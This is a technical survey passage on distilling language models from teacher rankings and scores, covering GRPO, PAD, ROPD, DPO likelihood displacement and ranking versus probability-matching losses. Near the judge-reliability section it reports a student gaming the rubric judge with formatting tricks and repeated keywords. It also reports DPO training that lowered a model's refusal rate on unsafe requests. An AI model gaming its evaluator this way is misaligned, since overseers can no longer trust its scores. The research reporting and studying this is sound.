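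GRPO preserves the order and relative spacing of the teacher's scores, but not their actual values. If a teacher gives four answers 9, 7, 7 and 5 points, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 7.4, 7.2, 7.2 and 7.0 give the same advantages. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) note in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that a change in the scoring affects the student only if it alters the order of the answers or their relative spacing. Two answers have only one gap between them, so there is no relative spacing to preserve, and the advantages are 1 and −1 however large the gap is. GRPO can also use a teacher that only ranks the answers, if each place is converted into points. For four answers, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

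*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the answers vary little in correctness. In the example above, gaps of 0.2 points have as much influence as gaps of 2 points, even though the smaller gaps may be noise in the teacher's scoring. If all the answers get the same score, the student learns nothing from that prompt.

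### From AI feedback to online AI feedback

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the idea of replacing human judges with a model in their 2022 work on reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They had a language model compare pairs of answers using principles that people had written. They then trained a reward model on its choices and used that reward model to train the student. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a later comparison that put the cost of AI feedback at a tenth of that of human feedback. But a reward model trained on earlier answers can become less reliable as the student's writing changes.

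Guo and colleagues (2024) removed the separate reward model. In their method, online AI feedback, the current student writes two answers, a prompted language model chooses the better one, and the student trains on that choice before writing again. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classes the method as an online form of DPO.

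He and colleagues compared online feedback with offline DPO on three tasks, counting how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. Online feedback raised this share from 67% to 78% for summaries of Reddit posts, from 81% to 90% for helpful dialogue, and from 78% to 84% for harmless dialogue. However, the helpful answers also grew from 275 to 654 characters on average, so some of that improvement may come from GPT-4-Turbo's tendency to prefer longer answers.

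Later methods kept the online loop but replaced the choice between two answers with a score for each. He et al. argue that a choice discards useful information, such as how much better one answer is. In their method, direct advantage regression, the student trains on all its answers in the ordinary way, but with more weight on those that score above the average for the prompt. It reached 98% on summaries, 93% on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness, with helpful answers of 362 characters. The scores alone do not explain this result, because PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, did worse with AI scores than online DPO did with AI choices on all three tasks.

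### Preference-Aligned Distillation

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, designed Preference-Aligned Distillation (PAD) to preserve the size of the differences between answers. For each prompt, the student writes four answers at a temperature of 0.8. The teacher reads each one, and its average log-probability per token gives a starting score:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_T(y \mid x)$$

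$|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_T$ is the teacher's probability. Without the division by length, every additional token would lower the score.

This is a likelihood ranking, and it can reward common wording instead of quality. Gu and colleagues give the example of "pros and cons" and "cons and pros", which mean the same, although a model gives the usual order a higher probability. To correct for this, they show the teacher all four answers as a multiple-choice question, with the letters assigned at random, and record the probability $p_{\text{sel}}$ of the teacher choosing each one. The calibrated score combines the two:

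$$\hat{r}(y) = (1-\alpha)\,r(y) + \alpha\log p_{\text{sel}}(y), \qquad \alpha = 0.8$$

If two answers have starting scores of −0.9 and −0.6, the second ranks higher by likelihood. If the teacher then chooses the first with a probability of 70% and the second with 30%, the calibrated scores are −0.47 and −1.08, so the first ranks higher.

One version of PAD sorts the answers by calibrated score and trains the student on that single order with a Plackett-Luce loss. The student's score for each answer is its average log-probability for that answer, multiplied by 10. The main version gives a probability to every possible order of the answers, so four answers have 24 orders. It uses the Plackett-Luce formula to turn the teacher's scores into one distribution over these orders and the student's scores into another. Training reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two.

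Fitting a distribution lets the student learn how certain the teacher's ranking is. Suppose one answer is slightly more informative than another, and their calibrated scores differ by 0.05. Once the scores are multiplied by 10, the better answer has a 62% chance of being ranked higher. If the worse answer contains something harmful and the gap is 0.5, the chance is 99%. The main version of PAD therefore also matches probabilities, but of orderings of answers rather than of words.

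Gu and colleagues tested PAD with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 teacher and a 2-billion-parameter student. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the student's answer to a fixed competitor's, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. All the preference methods trained the student on its own answers, using the teacher's multiple-choice judgments.

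| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting student) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 51.6 |
| Probability matching on the student's own text | 43.0 | 55.8 | 55.3 |
| DPO on the best and worst answer | 43.8 | 57.4 | 57.1 |
| PAD with a single order | 46.1 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| PAD with a distribution over orders | 49.6 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| None (teacher) | 55.3 | 61.2 | 87.4 |

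The distribution clearly beat the single order only on AlpacaEval. With a Llama-3 teacher and student, it led by 0.9 points there. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so chance alone can move a result by a point or two.

Most of the benefit came from the teacher's judgment in the multiple-choice question, and little from its likelihoods. When Gu and colleagues ranked by likelihood alone, training on the single order raised the student's AlpacaEval result by 0.8 points, compared with 6.6 points when they included the question. Training on the distribution raised it by 2.0 points without the question and 10.1 points with it. Gu and colleagues suggest dropping the likelihoods if slightly weaker results are acceptable.

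The choice of teacher also mattered more than the choice of loss. With PAD, a Llama student with 3 billion parameters reached 33.6% on AlpacaEval with a Llama teacher and 52.0% with the stronger Gemma teacher. With DPO and the Gemma teacher, the same student reached 49.4%. PAD compares only scores for whole answers, so the teacher and student can have different vocabularies, unlike in TSD-KD and O3PD.

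More answers per prompt also helped, but the number of possible orderings grows quickly, from 24 for four answers to 40,320 for eight. Gu and colleagues therefore split twelve answers into three rounds of four. This took 20% less training time than one round of twelve and gave a slightly better result (52.7% vs. 51.6%).

### Teachers that return only text

PAD needs the teacher's probabilities for the answers and for the letters. If these probabilities aren't available, the scores have to come from the teacher's text alone.

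In CoTD-PO, the teacher, GPT-4o, labels preferences between answers, and Niu and colleagues use these labels to fine-tune an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o also writes a line of reasoning for each prompt. The student reads this reasoning and writes eight answers, and the reward model scores them. A softmax turns the scores $r_i$ into target weights, and the student learns to spread its probability over the eight answers in the same proportions:

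$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i w_i \log\frac{p(y_i)^{\lambda}}{\sum_j p(y_j)^{\lambda}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

Here $p(y_i)$ is the student's probability for answer $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly differences in probability count. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give targets of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Another term trains the student to write the teacher's reasoning.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student, CoTD-PO raised the AlpacaEval score from 20.9% to 53.8%, close to the teacher's 57.5%. On Arena-Hard, the student rose from 21.3% to 49.5%, far below the teacher's 79.2%. When Niu and colleagues used the teacher's answers instead of the student's, the AlpacaEval score fell to 34.3%. When they used the student's answers but left out the teacher's reasoning, it was 46.7%. Training only on the best and worst of the student's answers gave 52.0%, so most of the gain did not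 depend on the full set of weights, although the student's answers became less varied. GPT-4o's contribution to the improvement is hard to determine because the reward model had already learned from other preference data.

A simpler option is to ask the teacher to score each of the student's answers in words or numbers, as on-policy verbal distillation (2026) does. Hong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) that a single score shows how good an answer is but not what it lacks. In their method, ROPD, the teacher sees four of its own answers and eight of the student's for each prompt, then writes a rubric of 4 to 12 yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. It then checks every student answer against these criteria without being told who wrote it. Each answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, and GRPO uses the eight scores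 to update the student.

Hong and colleagues give the example of a problem about when $n^3+3n^2+2n+1$ is divisible by 2024, which it never is because the expression is always odd. In one answer, the student factorised the first three terms correctly but missed the general argument. In another, it made up a derivation and guessed 337. These answers scored 0.77 and 0.23 with the rubric, and 0.70 and 0.55 with a single overall score. Hong and colleagues stress that the rubric's gap is 3.6 times as wide. But GRPO rescales the scores, so a wider gap helps only if it changes the order or relative spacing within the group of eight, or makes the ranking less sensitive to noise.

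The results fit this reading. With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, ROPD's rubrics raised a 4-billion-parameter student from 24.2% to 65.0% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. A single overall score from the same teacher raised it to 62.5%, and verbal scores to 61.6%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the rubrics' lead over the overall score is less than one problem, though ROPD also came first on the six other benchmarks. Rubrics written without the teacher's answers or without the student's did slightly worse than the overall score. Showing the teacher one of its own answers instead of four caused the largest drop, to 47.1%.

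These gains are for a student that answers without a separate thinking phase. With a thinking phase, the same student scored 70.4% before any training and 75.4% after ROPD. Part of the larger gain without thinking may therefore come from an ability the student already had when it used a thinking phase.

### Methods that only look like ranking

Some methods use the same losses without having the teacher compare the student's answers. *PLaD* (2024) pairs one answer from the teacher with one from the student and assumes that the teacher's is better. Its basic loss falls to zero once the student's log-probability for the teacher's answer exceeds that for its own by a set margin. This trains the student to favor the teacher's answers over its own, but gives it no information about which of its own answers is better. On a set of helpful dialogues, a reward model scored the trained student's answers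 higher than human-written ones 27.7% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the teacher's.

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same assumption in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on the teacher's answers, then trained it with DPO on pairs in which the teacher's answer was always labeled as preferred. The student's win rate against GPT-4o fell on all four text tasks, for example from 61% to 46% on geometry, possibly because the two answers differ in style as well as quality, so the student can reduce the loss by learning the style.

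In one method, the teacher writes one answer to each prompt and the student writes several. The student then scores its own answers, using the teacher's as a reference, and trains on the resulting order or on weights derived from the scores. Training on the order with DPO improved on the fine-tuned student in all four tasks and reached 63% on geometry, while training with the weights reached 72%. Because the student does the scoring, the result depends on how well a small model can judge its own work.

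In adversarial distillation, a model called a discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and its scores for new student answers become the reward. Ma and colleagues prove that the ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for an answer to the student's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The ranking therefore measures how typical an answer is of the teacher, not necessarily how good it is. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, this approach reached only 27.5% on AIME 2024. They suggest that the discriminator could distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's so easily that it gave all the student's answers nearly the same score.

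Another weakness is that the discriminator's target changes whenever the student does. To address this, Ma and colleagues fill half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier versions of the student. Average win rates in their chat tests were 1 to 2 percentage points higher than with training on current answers alone.

### What judging costs

Kou and colleagues chose a single reference answer per prompt to save calls to the teacher. For $N$ prompts, this takes $N$ calls, while judging $K$ answers to each prompt separately takes $NK$. With 10,000 prompts and eight answers each, that is 10,000 calls instead of 80,000. The reference answers do not depend on the student, so they can be reused in later rounds, whereas a judged ranking is out of date as soon as the student writes new answers.

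The number of calls is only a rough guide to the cost. PAD's multiple-choice question covers all the answers in one call, but the teacher still has to read them. Comparing eight answers pair by pair, in both orders, would take 56 calls per prompt. Having the teacher write a full reference answer can cost more than having it give a verdict of a few words. ROPD makes about 13 calls per prompt, for four teacher answers, one rubric and eight checks. Hong and colleagues estimate the total cost of a full training run at about $1,500.

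Another way to save money is to leave most of the judging to a cheaper model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment research, and the same model also does the routine judging. The more expensive Claude Opus 4.5 occasionally writes detailed feedback, which helps improve the cheaper judge. The paper treats training on Opus 4.5's scores throughout as an upper benchmark, but considers it impractical.

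### How reliable the judges are

Judges agree with people more often than chance, but far from always. Gu and colleagues tested the Gemma teacher on about 2,500 pairs of answers that people had ranked for AlpacaEval. It agreed with the human ranking 68% of the time when it answered a multiple-choice question. The AlpacaEval leaderboard lists GPT-4 at 69% and humans at 66%, so much of the disagreement comes from the task itself.

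A teacher can score each answer separately or choose between two answers. He and colleagues had ten language models judge pairs of answers both ways, and scoring agreed with human preferences more often in every case they could measure. With GPT-4, scoring agreed 76% of the time on summaries and choosing agreed 73% of the time. On harmlessness, the rates were 79% for scoring and 56% for choosing.

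Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, may be part of the explanation. He and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A judge that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50% on this measure, and GPT-4 did not score much higher on harmlessness. Averaging makes the evaluation fair but doesn't make individual choices more reliable. PAD's random letters prevent the teacher from systematically favouring any one answer, but they add some noise. Scoring each answer on its own avoids position bias because there is no order.

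Length is harder to deal with, because the longer answer is sometimes better. In multiple-choice questions, the Gemma teacher preferred the longer answer 65% of the time and a Llama teacher 75%. Gu and colleagues also tried asking the teacher to judge separately whether each answer was correct. The Gemma teacher then chose the longer answer only 52% of the time, but its agreement with people fell to 61%, and a student trained on these judgments reached 44.1% on AlpacaEval instead of 49.6%.

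The same preference can distort the test results. On AlpacaEval without the correction for length, PAD's student won 59.5% of its comparisons and its teacher won 42.5%. With the correction, the student won 49.6% and the teacher 55.3%.

Self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own text, is less direct when a teacher ranks only the student's answers, but the teacher may still favour answers that resemble its own. Hong and colleagues hid the source of each answer from the judge. When they revealed it, the student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 65.0% to 61.8%. This is weak evidence because the drop is about one problem out of 30. The judge can also still see the style of each answer when the source is hidden.

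Ranking by likelihood has a stronger form of this bias because it directly measures how closely an answer resembles what the teacher would write. Hong and colleagues collected 3,120 student answers to the AIME problems and compared correct answers with incorrect ones. The rubric scored the correct answer higher 90% of the time. The teacher's average log-probability did so only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. They pooled answers to different problems, so these figures do not show exactly how well each signal orders answers to the same problem, but they are consistent with PAD's results without the multiple-choice question.

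Training also rewards the student for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Hong and colleagues found that in fewer than 2% of cases, mostly early in training, the student earned a high rubric score without a sound answer by using formatting tricks or repeating expected keywords. They limit this by giving a high weight to at least one criterion that checks the final answer. This safeguard is harder to apply to essays or advice, which have no single answer to check.

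## How does learning from a ranking differ from matching probabilities?

Learning from a ranking and matching the teacher's probabilities can train the same student in different directions, even when the ranking and the probabilities come from the same logits. A three-token example shows this.

### One order, two teachers

Suppose the student's logits for tokens A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The teacher's order is B, A, C. Under the Plackett-Luce model, these logits give B a 24% chance of coming first, and A then has an 88% chance of coming second. The teacher's order therefore has a probability of about 0.22, and the loss is 1.53.

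A logit's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that logit rises. Training lowers logits with a positive gradient and raises those with a negative one. For each choice in the Plackett-Luce formula, a token's gradient is the student's probability for it among the tokens still available, minus 1 if the teacher chose that token. The first choice gives (+0.67, −0.76, +0.09) for A, B and C. The second, between A and C, gives (−0.12, 0, +0.12). The sum is (+0.55, −0.76, +0.21), so B's logit rises while those of A and C fall.

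With the forward KL, a token's gradient is the student's probability minus the teacher's. The table compares the ranking gradient with the matching gradients for two teachers that both rank the tokens B, A, C.

| Training signal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking: B, A, C | +0.55 | −0.76 | +0.21 |
| Matching a confident teacher (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) | +0.37 | −0.41 | +0.04 |
| Matching a less certain teacher (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) | +0.27 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

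All three signals lower A and raise B, but their effects on C differ. The student gives C a probability of 0.09, which is higher than the confident teacher's and lower than the less certain teacher's. Matching therefore lowers C in the first case and raises it in the second. Ranking lowers C in both cases because C comes last.

For any list, a Plackett-Luce loss raises the teacher's first choice and lowers its last, whatever the student's current probabilities are. If the student gave B a probability of 0.99, training on the ranking would raise it further, while matching probabilities would lower it for both teachers. The adjacent loss in O3PD moves the three tokens in the same directions as the Plackett-Luce loss, with gradients of (+0.61, −0.73, +0.12) before averaging.

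The forward KL has little effect on very unlikely tokens, whereas a pairwise ranking loss has a gradient of at least 0.5 on any reversed pair, however unlikely both tokens are. But a student trained on a ranking also learns any noise in the teacher's order. Li, Zhou and Song argue in *BiLD* (2024) that much of the long tail of unlikely tokens is noise. When they limited the KL loss to the top 1,024 tokens, the student improved in three of their four teacher-student pairs. A list of eight or ten tokens avoids most of this tail.

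### Changes in the teacher's scores that do not matter

A ranking loss uses only the order of the teacher's scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves the training target the same. Han and colleagues also examine which changes leave other losses unaffected. The KL target stays the same only if one adds the same constant to all the teacher's logits. Two methods from image classification, Logit Standardization and DIST, are also unaffected when one multiplies the logits by a positive number, but not when some gaps between logits grow more than others.

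Temperature is the most practical example. At a temperature of 2, the confident teacher's probabilities change from 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05 to about 0.35, 0.51 and 0.14. If the student's temperature stays at 1, matching now raises C instead of lowering it, even though the teacher and its ranking are the same. Matching probabilities requires choosing a temperature, and Han and colleagues found that the best choice varied from one teacher-student pair to another.

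This invariance holds only if the teacher always returns the same order. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) studies comparisons that vary at random according to the Bradley-Terry model. It compares training on the original scores with training on evenly spaced scores in the same order. The evenly spaced scores produced a more accurate ranking, especially with few comparisons and for answers whose original scores were close. The better answer wins 73% of comparisons when the score gap is 1 but only 52% when it is 0.1, so with the smaller gap, the worse answer often wins most of a small sample. When judgments are noisy, the size of the gaps therefore affects what the student learns, even though the loss never uses the scores directly.

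### Where training stops

Matching stops changing the student once its probabilities equal the teacher's. A student with probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 already matches the less certain teacher, so the matching gradient is zero. The ranking gradient at the same point is (+0.13, −0.55, +0.42), so training on the ranking would move the student's probabilities away from the teacher's.

When the order of a pair is fixed, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening the gap between the two logits even after the student has the order right, because the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. The gradient on each logit has a magnitude of 0.27 when the better token leads by 1, 0.12 when it leads by 2, and 0.007 when it leads by 5. If training could adjust the two logits freely with a learning rate of 1, the lead would take about 75 steps to grow from 0 to 5 and about 11,000 to reach 10.

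In practice, training usually ends long before the student becomes certain. Han and colleagues trained for 100 steps, and the O3PD student they examined kept a higher entropy than the student trained to match probabilities. The logits also share network weights, so widening one gap between logits can narrow another.

Preferences that vary from judge to judge do have a stopping point. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive it for DPO. If a share $\alpha$ of judges prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the best possible student satisfies

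$$\frac{p^*(y_w \mid x)}{p^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and 60% of judges in favour, training should make the ratio about 58 times as large as in the reference model. As the share approaches 100%, the ideal ratio grows without limit, so a teacher that always gives the same verdict leaves no finite ratio to aim for, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalises moving away from the reference model. TSD-KD also has a matching term, which limits this movement by pulling the student back towards the teacher's probabilities.

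### Tokens outside the list

In each row of the table above, the gradients add up to zero, apart from rounding, because adding the same constant to the logits of A, B and C does not change the loss. If these three tokens were the whole vocabulary, adding the constant would not change their probabilities either. But a real model has many other tokens, so adding the constant shifts probability between these three and the rest.

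Suppose the unlisted tokens together have 9% of the student's probability. If the logits of A, B and C all fall by 3, the unlisted tokens' share rises to 67%, but the ranking loss is still 1.53. The loss does not directly cause such a shift, since its gradients sum to zero. But the same weights produce the listed and unlisted logits, so updating them can cause a shift as a side effect, and the loss does nothing to prevent it.

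Matching probabilities over the full vocabulary would control how much total probability the student gives to tokens outside a short list, but matching over the list alone may not. Song and Zheng describe three ways to handle the probability outside the list: discard it, rescale the listed probabilities to sum to 1, or pool all the other tokens into a single entry. With rescaling, a constant added to all the listed logits cancels out, as it does in a ranking loss. A pooled entry controls the total probability of the unlisted tokens, but not how it is divided among them. The problem therefore comes from using a short list, and it affects rescaled matching as well as ranking.

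TSD-KD's ranking loss does not directly raise the probability of a good token that is missing from the student's list, such as "isolate" in the equation example, but matching the full distribution with the forward KL does. If the teacher gives token D a probability of 0.30 and the student gives it 0.001, the gradient on D's logit is −0.30, which pushes the logit up strongly.

The matching term that Kim and Baek added for hard questions barely changes the student's probability for a token like D. The term is close to the reverse KL, so its gradient on a token is roughly proportional to the student's probability for that token, and for D it is smaller than 0.001. The term is much better at shifting probability among tokens that already have substantial probability under the student than at raising the probability of unlikely ones.

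### When both answers become less likely

The same weakness can be more serious when the teacher ranks whole answers, because the two answers it compares are a tiny part of everything the student could write. When DPO makes both answers less probable, the lost probability moves to answers the teacher never compared. If the two answers start at 10% each and end at 5% and 0.1%, almost 15% of the total probability has moved to those other answers.

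Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They found it even when they used DPO on a single prompt to train a model to prefer one single-token reply over another. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The largest drop in the preferred reply's probability, averaged over ten runs, ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

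Displacement can be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability for "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were other forms of "yes", with different capitalization or a leading space.

Razin and colleagues attribute the effect to how a model computes logits. Each token has a fixed list of numbers, its unembedding, which the model multiplies by its internal state to get the token's logit. Training on a preference moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. If the two unembeddings are similar, the difference may have little to do with the preferred token and may favour a third one.

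A simplified model with one number per token shows how this can happen. "Never" is −2, "No" is −1 and "Yes" is +1, and each token's logit is its number multiplied by the internal state. If the state starts at −1, the logits are 2, 1 and −1, and "No" has a probability of 26%. "No" has a higher logit than "Never" only if the state is positive, so training "No" to rank above "Never" raises the state. At a state of +1, the logits are −2, −1 and 1. "No" now ranks above "Never", but its probability has fallen to 11%, while that of "Yes" has risen from 4% to 84%.

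With longer answers, the effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. They identified the pairs that contributed most to the problem by measuring how similar the model's internal states were for the two answers in each pair. Removing those pairs prevented the drop and worked better than adding an ordinary training loss on the preferred answers.

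This is especially likely when the student writes both answers, since two samples from the same model are often alike. It matters most on tasks where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement to earlier findings that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics, where most of the answers that could gain probability are wrong.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also affects prompts the model did not see in training. Displacement can also build up as training continues. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries. With DPO, 99.99% of the preferred answers that had become less probable after one pass through the data became even less probable in the second pass, compared with 10.91% with a modified loss, SquaredPO.

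GRPO has a milder version of the problem. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that the probability of correct answers sometimes fell or hardly rose during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) traced this to the incorrect answers in each group. When training ignored them, the model's confidence in the correct answers grew considerably more on most questions. Penalising incorrect answers may still be useful, since it can encourage the model to explore.

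The "squeezing effect", which *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) attributes to Ren and Sutherland, is one explanation of where the probability goes. Lowering the probability of a rejected answer tends to concentrate probability on the most likely token at each position, whether or not that token belongs to the preferred answer. In that paper's experiments, which included an ordinary training loss on the preferred answers, those answers mostly kept their probability.

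Token-level ranking could cause displacement too. O3PD's loss for each pair of tokens also depends only on the gap between them, and neighbouring tokens on a teacher's list can be close in meaning. But O3PD compares eight tokens at once and updates its lists as the student changes, so the results for a single repeated pair may not apply.

### Why preference-trained models still misrank

A student may also fail to learn the order at all. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. They found that models from 2023 and 2024 that had already undergone preference training, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on most of the common preference datasets.

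Chen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy four of these models would have reached if training had achieved its theoretical optimum. The models' actual accuracy was 53% to 54% with probabilities adjusted for length, and 40% to 42% without the adjustment. Their accuracy at the optimum would have been 19 to 59 percentage points higher. In the researchers' own DPO runs, with three models of similar or smaller size, training corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the models initially ranked in the wrong order before they began to overfit.

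DPO measures each answer's probability against the reference model. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer is 50 higher than for the preferred one, which is possible with long answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at 0.69. If training reduces the difference from 50 to 20, the loss drops to 0.05, although the rejected answer is still more probable. The order reverses only when the loss falls below 0.007. DPO can therefore remove most of its loss by raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's, without making the preferred answer the more probable of the two.

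This explanation does not apply to TSD-KD's ranking term or to O3PD, because neither compares the student with a reference model. In O3PD, a pair's loss falls below 0.69 exactly when the student orders the pair correctly. PAD, the answer-level method that trains on a distribution over orders, also scores answers without a reference model.

Zhang and Ranganath, who also worked on the misranking study, later questioned how much misranking matters. In *Preference learning made easy* (2025), they argue that ranking accuracy is a poor measure of a model because it uses fixed pairs of answers that the model might hardly ever write. They favour the win rate, which measures how often judges prefer what the model does write. Chen and colleagues had already found that the two measures rise together early in DPO training, but that ranking accuracy later keeps rising while the win rate falls.

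Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested in *FocalPO* whether training should concentrate on the pairs the model misranks. DPO already gives these pairs the most weight, and giving them even more made the results worse. Giving them less raised Llama-3-Instruct's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.2% to 54.7%, and a Mistral model's from 20.6% to 22.5%. A student may therefore gain more from strengthening preferences it has partly learned than from trying to correct its worst misrankings.

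A student may also misrank outputs because it is too limited. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can reverse the order of preferences if no setting of the model's weights can represent the rewards behind them. In that case, the result also depends heavily on which pairs are in the data. This could be a problem in distillation, where the student is often much smaller than the teacher.

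### Losses that keep the gaps

Some methods compare tokens with one another, as ranking does, but also preserve the size of the gaps between their scores. BiLD uses two lists at each position, one with the teacher's top eight tokens and one with the student's. For each list, it calculates the 28 pairwise differences between the tokens' logits in each model. A softmax turns each model's differences into a distribution, and training reduces the KL divergence between the two distributions.

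In the three-token example, the confident teacher's logit for B is 0.77 higher than its logit for A, while the less certain teacher's is only 0.12 higher. BiLD gives the student different targets for these two teachers, although both rank the tokens in the same order. Li and colleagues also found that low temperatures made the results much worse.

Li and colleagues tested BiLD on 13 language datasets with four teacher-student pairs. Students' average accuracy was 0.64 to 3.52 percentage points higher with BiLD than with the ordinary KL loss, and the smallest student, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, gained the most. That student's top eight tokens also had a 69% overlap with the teacher's, up from 62% with the KL loss. The student learns nothing from BiLD about tokens outside the two lists, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a loss of knowledge.

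Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching*, extend the comparison to every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. If $z^S$ and $z^T$ are the student's and the teacher's logits, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSD}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\left[(z^S_j - z^S_i) - (z^T_j - z^T_i)\right]^2$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of each pair. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion pairs, but if each weight is the product of two single-token weights, the cost of computing the gradient grows only in proportion to the size of the vocabulary.

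Kim and colleagues argue that the softmax hides useful differences between logits. In their example, one teacher has logits of −1, −4 and 4 for three tokens, and another has 1, −9 and 6. Both give the third token a probability of about 99.3%, so the KL loss treats them almost identically. Ranking cannot distinguish them either, because both teachers put the tokens in the same order. But the first two tokens' logits differ by 3 for one teacher and 10 for the other, and Concrete Score Distillation trains the student to reproduce these differences.

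This method is still a form of matching probabilities. Kim and colleagues prove that a student with enough capacity reaches a loss of zero only when its probabilities equal the teacher's. Their loss differs from KL divergence mainly in how much weight it gives each error during training, which matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Direct logit distillation, an older method, is stricter because it requires the student's logits to equal the teacher's.

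| Loss | Changes to the teacher's logits that have no effect | Where training stops |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit distillation | None | Equal logits |
| Forward KL | Adding a constant to all | Equal probabilities |
| Concrete Score Distillation | Adding a constant to all | Equal probabilities |
| BiLD | Adding a constant to all | Equal gaps within each list |
| O3PD and TSD-KD's ranking term | Any change that preserves the order | No finite point |

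### The case for teaching probabilities

A ranking omits the relative sizes of the teacher's probabilities, which Hinton and colleagues saw as a source of knowledge for the student. In language, these sizes show whether more than one word is acceptable. If B and A are "large" and "big", a teacher might give them 45% and 40% because either would do. Matching these probabilities teaches the student to use both words, but a ranking loss favours "large" as strongly as it would if "big" were a mistake.

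Confidence may be worth teaching because some people use a model's probabilities to decide when to trust it. They need those probabilities to be calibrated, so that when the model is 70% confident, it is right about 70% of the time. Order-only training has no target for confidence, so the student's calibration depends on where it started and when training stopped.

Han and colleagues reply that a teacher's confidence reflects the teacher's own ability, which a small student may be unable to match. If a teacher is 95% confident and right 95% of the time, a student that copies this confidence but is right only 70% of the time will be overconfident. This is a good reason not to copy the teacher's confidence exactly, but it does not show that the student should ignore it. A student might benefit from learning which of the teacher's preferences are strong, even if its own probabilities should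 be less confident.

*ResponseRank* (2025) offers some support for this from reward model training. It uses how long people take to choose between two answers as a clue to how strongly they prefer one. In its tests, this helped the reward model estimate the strength of preferences and predict which answer people would choose. Information about preference strength can therefore improve what a model learns about the order itself, at least when the comparisons come from people, whose choices vary.

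## How much supervision does a ranking carry?

Information theory measures the content of a message in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely. A message that picks one of $N$ possibilities carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, and it carries that much only if all $N$ seemed equally likely to the receiver. A list of $k$ items has $k!$ possible orders (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $k$), so one ranking carries at most $\log_2(k!)$ bits. That is 1 bit for two items, 4.6 for four, 15.3 for eight and 21.8 for ten.

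### Upper limits

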